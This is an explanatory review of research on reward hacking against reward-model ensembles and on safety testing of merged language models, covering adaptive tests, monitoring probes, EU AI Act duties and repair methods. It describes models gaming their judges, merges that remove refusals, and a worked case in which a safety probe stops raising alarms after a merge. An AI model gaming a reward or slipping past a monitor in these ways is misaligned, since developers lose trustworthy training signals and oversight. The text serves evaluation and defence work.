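Judges are also used in training. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by how much it predicts people would like them. A developer trains a language model to produce answers with high scores, but the language model also learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. This is called reward hacking, and from 2023 researchers tried to prevent it with ensembles.

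In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, so they could tell when scores rose while quality fell. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement (half the variance of the scores in their main tests).

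Suppose all five models give an honest answer 1.5, while four give a bad answer 1 and the fifth gives it 6. The bad answer's mean is 2, so it ranks higher under the mean. Its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score is 2 − ½ · 4 = 0, both below the honest answer's 1.5, so it ranks lower under the other two rules. But if all five models give the bad answer a 2, it ranks higher under all three rules.

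When the language model picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented reward hacking in these tests. Using the mean score did not prevent it when Coste and colleagues had flipped a quarter of the training labels. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced hacking but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

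Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less reason for optimism in *Helping or Herding?*, which used preferences collected from people. They pre-trained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. In a summarisation test, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members came from the same pre-trained model, and to 90% for one whose members came from different pre-trained models.

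Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. Training against these ensembles produced summaries twice as long as before, and a chat assistant that wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes answers far from the reward models' training data, where the reward models all extrapolate the same way. The random label errors in the study by Coste and colleagues don't favour lists or length, which may be why their ensembles looked more successful.

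### Averaging the weights of reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. A language model trained with an average of six was preferred over one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Reward hacking set in later but still occurred. Going from six to ten reward models delayed it further without improving the best result. (The preferences came from the same large model that had labelled the training data, so the test would miss any bias of that model.)

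Ramé and colleagues also give a theory of how the two kinds of averaging differ. In a simplified two-layer network, suppose that a training run learns to use a given feature with probability p. An ensemble of many such networks gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the weights scales both the part that detects the feature and the part that uses it by p, so the feature's strength is scaled by p². A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps 81% of its strength, and one that 20% learn keeps 4%. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks of single runs, such as memorised labelling mistakes. In an experiment with a quarter of the labels swapped, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble.

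By the same formula, if every run learns to reward lists, then p = 1 and averaging doesn't weaken the flaw at all. Averaging also needs models with no barrier between them, so Ramé and colleagues started all of theirs from the same pre-training, which rules out the separate pre-training that gave Eisenstein and colleagues their most varied ensembles. A developer who averages reward models therefore has to guard against both epistasis and correlation, but the usual protection against epistasis, starting from the same pre-training, makes correlation worse.

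### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

Later work explains why ensembles are only a partial fix. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training against it converges to the result of training against their average reward. That average is the true reward if the models are unbiased, but it keeps any bias they share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If five judges all give an essay a 7, it may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and all five scored it 3 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence.

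They also show how searching for high scores makes errors worse. If v is the variance of the ensemble's error and a program picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected amount by which the score overstates that answer's quality is at most

√(2v · ln K),

apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt, provided the errors have no unusually heavy tails. Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies this limit by √5, or about 2.2. Adding judges lowers v, but only down to the part they share. In a test on school mathematics, a panel of five judges picked correct answers slightly more often than single judges did, and no cleverer way of weighting the five reliably beat the plain mean.

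In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried a more varied panel. They trained a small language model on school mathematics and rewarded it when evaluator models judged its answer correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in longer runs it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and assert that it was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different developers made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

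Variety is more useful when someone can check the results. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that diverse teams of AI agents will make more discoveries than any single model, because they search more widely and don't settle on one idea too early. If the team can recognise a correct solution, such as a proof that a computer can verify, only one member has to find it, whereas a majority vote is right only if most members are.

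## What failed merges imply for testing and oversight

A merged model has new weights and no separate members to test, unlike an ensemble, whose members evaluators can test one at a time. Any tests the parent models passed were run on different weights.

### Why approved parents are not enough

Experiments have shown that merging two or three acceptable models can produce an unacceptable one. One of Hammoud and colleagues' merged models was much less safe than any of the three models it was made from. Merging preserves ordinary skills no more reliably than safety, and Song and Zheng write that it is unpredictable which capabilities survive. These failures were accidental, but *When Skills Meet Safety* also cites 2026 research on models that are safe separately and dangerous once merged.

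Each merged model therefore needs its own approval. Approving every combination in advance is impractical, since ten approved models can be combined in 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 ways, not counting different choices of coefficients. Small changes to the coefficients can matter too, as when Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mixed a little of a base model into a chat model.

The parents' test results are still useful for comparison. If the merged model fails a test that the base model and both parents passed, the merge is the likely cause. If the base model also failed the test, the merged model may have inherited the problem from it.

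### Fixed requests and adaptive tests

Most safety tests of merged models give the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers. In an adaptive test, the testers adjust their requests to the particular model, as a determined attacker would. *When Skills Meet Safety* introduces SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark that compares the two kinds of test.

The researchers made 120 merged models from three chat models, using two fine-tunes of each, four merging methods and five coefficients. One fine-tune added mathematical skill, and the other was a public model whose makers had removed its refusals. The researchers tested all 120 merged models on 400 fixed requests and ran adaptive tests on a smaller selection, using 50 of those requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two AI judges agreed.

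The table gives the percentage of those 50 requests that received a harmful answer. The merged models in it were made with plain task arithmetic, using a coefficient of 0.6.

| Model | Fixed requests | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 48 |
| with mathematics | 10 | 28 |
| with refusals removed | 52 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 22 |
| with mathematics | 6 | 12 |
| with refusals removed | 30 | 34 |
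| Mistral-7B | 50 | 50 |
| with mathematics | 64 | 54 |
| with refusals removed | 58 | 68 |

On a fixed set of requests, merging in a mathematics fine-tune seemed to make Qwen and Llama safer. The researchers attribute most of this improvement to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so it is probably not a real safety gain. Mistral, which refused far fewer requests to begin with, became less safe with either fine-tune. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results, so the choice of fine-tune and base model mattered much more than the method.

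The Qwen and Llama merges with mathematics both look safe on fixed requests, but under the adaptive test the Qwen merge gave harmful answers more than twice as often. The 28% figure comes from only 50 requests, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 42%. The researchers also put each request in six standard wordings and counted a failure if any of them drew a harmful answer. This rewording test isn't adaptive, because every model got the same wordings, but it found a larger gap. Qwen merges with mathematics gave harmful answers to 66–76% of requests, compared with 22–24% for Llama merges with mathematics.

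In the researchers' data, a high failure rate on fixed requests is a good warning of poor robustness, but a low rate is much less informative. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that results on fixed requests don't predict robustness. Across the 21 models for which they list both results, failure rates on fixed requests and under the adaptive test have a correlation of about 0.89 (helped somewhat by the use of the same 50 requests for both). However, nine of the models gave harmful answers to at most 24% of the fixed requests, and their failure rates under the adaptive test ranged from 6% to 48%.

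When the researchers added mathematics to three more chat models, results on plain fixed requests predicted results on the rewording test just as poorly. The merge based on Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, the lowest rate among the six bases, but to 60% under the rewording test. The rate for the Qwen2.5-14B merge rose from 14% to 70%, while the rate for the Phi-4-mini merge was 14% on both.

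An adaptive test isn't enough on its own either. The Gemma merge gave almost no harmful answers under the adaptive test, so an evaluator who used only that test would have passed it. Phi-4-mini did worse on the adaptive test than on the other one, giving harmful answers to 32% of requests. An evaluator should run several kinds of test and judge the model by its worst result.

Most of this weakness existed before merging. Unmerged Gemma gave harmful answers to 64% of requests in the rewording test, and unmerged Qwen did worse on the adaptive test than its merge with a mathematics model. This is a reason to run the same tests on the base model, since a developer might otherwise spend weeks adjusting a merge to remove a flaw that the base model already had.

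### Monitors built for a parent

Some safety measures monitor a model while it runs. Merging affects a monitor that reads just the requests and replies only if the replies change in a way it can't handle. Merging is more likely to affect a probe, because a probe is a small classifier trained to read the hidden states of one particular model.

Suppose a probe built for a chat model scores harmful requests 8 and harmless ones 2, and raises an alarm above 5. The developer merges the chat model with a specialist model whose hidden states would score 1 for both kinds of request. If the merged model's hidden states lie midway between those of its parents, harmful requests now score 4.5 and harmless ones 1.5. The alarm never sounds, although the probe still separates the two kinds. Lowering the threshold to 3 would fix this, but no threshold will help if the merged model no longer distinguishes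 harmful requests in the layer the probe reads.

This example is an inference, but a plausible one. Song and Zheng note that averaging two separately trained networks can produce hidden states unlike those of either parent, even when the parents' units are matched first. The problem should be smaller when both networks are fine-tuned from the same base model.

Choudhary and colleagues provide some evidence about interpretability findings, which describe how a network's parts produce its behaviour. In the experiment where merging mostly removed harm recognition, they also mapped which of the model's 104 attention heads each version needed. They replaced the output of selected heads with its average value and searched for the smallest set of working heads that kept performance within 3% of its original level. The model trained to grade harm needed 76 heads, and the model trained to refuse needed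 63.

The merged models still needed 49% to 65% of the grading model's heads, yet they graded most prompts wrongly. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the heads survived but stopped working. The overlap is weaker evidence of survival than it appears. By their counts, each merged model needed 54 to 66 of the 104 heads (52–63%), and a random choice of that many would include about the same share of the grading model's heads.

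The map of the refusal model was also a poor guide to the merged model. After merging with DARE and TIES, only 5 of the 17 heads that the refusal model alone had needed were necessary, but the merged model still refused most harmful requests. Merged models also depended on heads that neither parent had needed. Choudhary and colleagues treat each map as one valid solution among several, so two maps of the same model might differ too.

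This evidence comes from one small model and one pair of fine-tunes, and it concerns maps of heads rather than probes. But it suggests that developers should recheck any such finding after a merge. Rechecking a probe takes little work. Developers can run the merged model on requests already labelled harmful or harmless, see whether the probe's scores still separate them, and reset the threshold. If the monitor is a language model from the same family, it may also share the merged model's mistakes, as AI judges do.

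### Who is responsible for a merged model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

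This test suits fine-tuning, where a bigger change usually takes more computation. It suits merging badly. The European Commission estimates training computation as

6 · P · D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Merging two models of this size takes a few operations per weight, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁰ in all. If only the arithmetic of the merge counts, it falls short of the threshold by a factor of several trillion.

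But under an annex to the guidelines, when a developer merges or averages weights to make a new model, the computation used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. The European Commission gives this rule for a different threshold, 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk. It is unclear whether the rule also applies to the one-third test.

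If it does, the outcome depends on what counts as part of the modification. Suppose a base model took 100 units of computation to train, a chat fine-tune of it took another 2, and a separate medical fine-tune of it took another 5. A developer then adds the medical task vector to the chat model. If only the medical fine-tuning counts, the modification used 5/102 of the chat model's computation, or about 5%. If everything that went into the medical model counts, it used 105/102, or about 103%. The lower figure seems more sensible, because the chat model already includes the base model's training, but a developer can't be certain that a court would agree.

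The same rule could push a merged model over the systemic-risk threshold. If two separately trained models each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, their total would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, although neither model would alone. This may seldom matter, because separately trained models rarely merge well.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so a merge that used almost no computation but removed a model's refusals could still count as a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more narrowly, with modifiers becoming providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original computation. It also notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

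*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guest post by compliance professionals, points out that the computation test can miss modifications that take little computation but substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act assumes a more orderly chain of suppliers than exists, now that many developers combine several models in one product.

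An alternative is to measure the change in behaviour directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research service, discusses comparing either the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that comparing profiles misses. If a model and its merged descendant each get 80 questions out of 100 right, but not the same 80, their scores match even though up to 40 answers have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Either comparison would work for a merge, however little computation the merge used.

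Responsibility can also arise in ways that don't depend on computation. Endal and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a high-risk system, such as some used in medicine, can become its provider if the original safety assessment didn't foresee the change and the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the system's model with a merged one could be such a change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance that also takes into account who has operational control over the resulting system.

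The position is simpler for a company that merges its own models. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of one continuous life cycle, and cites weight merging as a reason for defining models broadly. The company remains responsible and must keep its documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also keep assessing that risk.

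### Records of a model's parents

Even someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has limited duties. The European Commission asks them to document only the changes and any new training data. For a merge, a proper account of the changes would have to name the other parents, since the changes came from them. But providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from keeping technical documentation, and many public merges are likely to fall into this group. The people who make these merges still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, if they count as providers at all.

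Much of the record-keeping depends on habit, and most model listings on Hugging Face don't include a parent model. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which developers document every change they make to a model, whether or not the law requires it.

A useful record of a merge only has to list the exact version of each parent and of the base model, the method, the coefficients and, for a method such as DARE that drops changes at random, the random seed. Anyone with the same files and software can then repeat the merge and check that it produces the published weights, which is rarely possible for a model made by training. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used model, these records would also help people find and retest the models merged from it.

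### Screening, sweeping and repair

Developers can reject some bad merges before making them. One method is to look for signs of trouble in the parents, such as dissimilar hidden states. *When Skills Meet Safety* presents a check that uses only weights. The researchers compared each base model with a version that had lost its refusals, and took the main directions of the difference to represent safety. For a task vector τ, they then computed

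overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²,

where Pτ is the part of τ that lies along those directions. An overlap near 1 means that the fine-tune changed little except the model's refusals.

Fine-tunes for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law had overlaps of about 0.001, and the model with its refusals removed had an overlap of 0.99. The 0.99 was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers had used that kind of model to find the directions. Another model, which had lost its refusals through ordinary further training, had an overlap of 0.001. Merging it into Qwen raised the share of fixed requests that got harmful answers from 20% to 47%. The overlap screen did not flag this model, but a direct test would have exposed it, since it gave harmful answers to 63% of fixed requests before merging. So testing each parent directly is the better screen whenever developers can run the model.

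Developers can also test several merging coefficients instead of one. When the researchers merged Qwen with the model that had lost its refusals, harmful answers to fixed requests rose from 30% to 52% to 66% as the coefficient went from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1. For the merge with the mathematics fine-tune, the adaptive test gave 38%, 28% and 36%, which shows no clear trend. Testing several coefficients can reveal merges that are less safe than either parent, which testing only the parents would miss.

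Choosing the setting with the lowest measured failure rate tends to understate its true rate, though. Suppose that five settings all have a true failure rate of 30%, and a developer tests each on 50 requests. The standard error is √(0.3 · 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the five errors are independent, the lowest of the five results will average about 22%. Reporting that figure would make the model look safer than it is, so the chosen setting needs a final test on fresh requests.

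Moving an unsafe merge's weights back towards the aligned model may restore some safety. With the model that had lost its refusals, lowering the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.2 cut Qwen's harmful answers to the 400 fixed requests from 46% to 26%, compared with 20% for Qwen alone. A more selective repair, SubSafe-Merge, subtracts only the part of the task vector that lies along the safety directions. It cut harmful answers to 18% and left Qwen's mathematics score at 80%.

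This result shows that the method can undo a harmful merge, but not that it can preserve a useful skill from a fine-tune that also damages safety. Removing the part of the vector along those directions, which held 99% of its squared length, left only about a tenth of its original length. The repaired model was therefore almost the original Qwen, which also scored 80% in mathematics. The method did not help the model that the screen had missed, where harmful answers stayed at 45%.

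Neither kind of repair reliably fixes a weakness in the aligned model itself. A Qwen merge moved all the way back to the aligned model still fails on 48% of requests under the adaptive test.

### The cost of testing again

Running a full set of tests after every merge could remove much of merging's main advantage, which is that it needs few resources. A thorough safety evaluation can take far more computation than the merge itself, as well as the time of skilled people.

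A merged model needs testing before release, but so does a model fine-tuned on both tasks, and merging still avoids that fine-tuning.

Basic tests also take little computation compared with training. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one. If a model writes 500 tokens in reply to each of 400 requests, it generates 200,000 tokens, which takes about as much computation as training on 67,000. A fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens takes about 150 times as much. Adaptive tests can easily take hundreds of times as much computation as a single pass through the requests, which may be more than the fine-tuning that merging avoided.

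Developers can reduce the computation this takes by saving the largest tests for the last few candidates. According to Song and Zheng, an evolutionary search for good coefficients may evaluate hundreds of candidates, and developers often use small samples of the test data first and run full benchmarks only on the best. For example, checking 300 candidates on 100 questions each takes 30,000 answers, and testing the best three on 2,000 safety questions each adds 6,000, or 20%. The early checks should also include some harmful requests, because a search that measures only skill doesn't favor safe candidates.

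For a hobbyist who merges two models without searching for the best combination and gives the result away, almost any serious test costs more than the merge. But thousands of people may download the same file, and one published evaluation would serve them all, as long as it identifies the exact weights tested.
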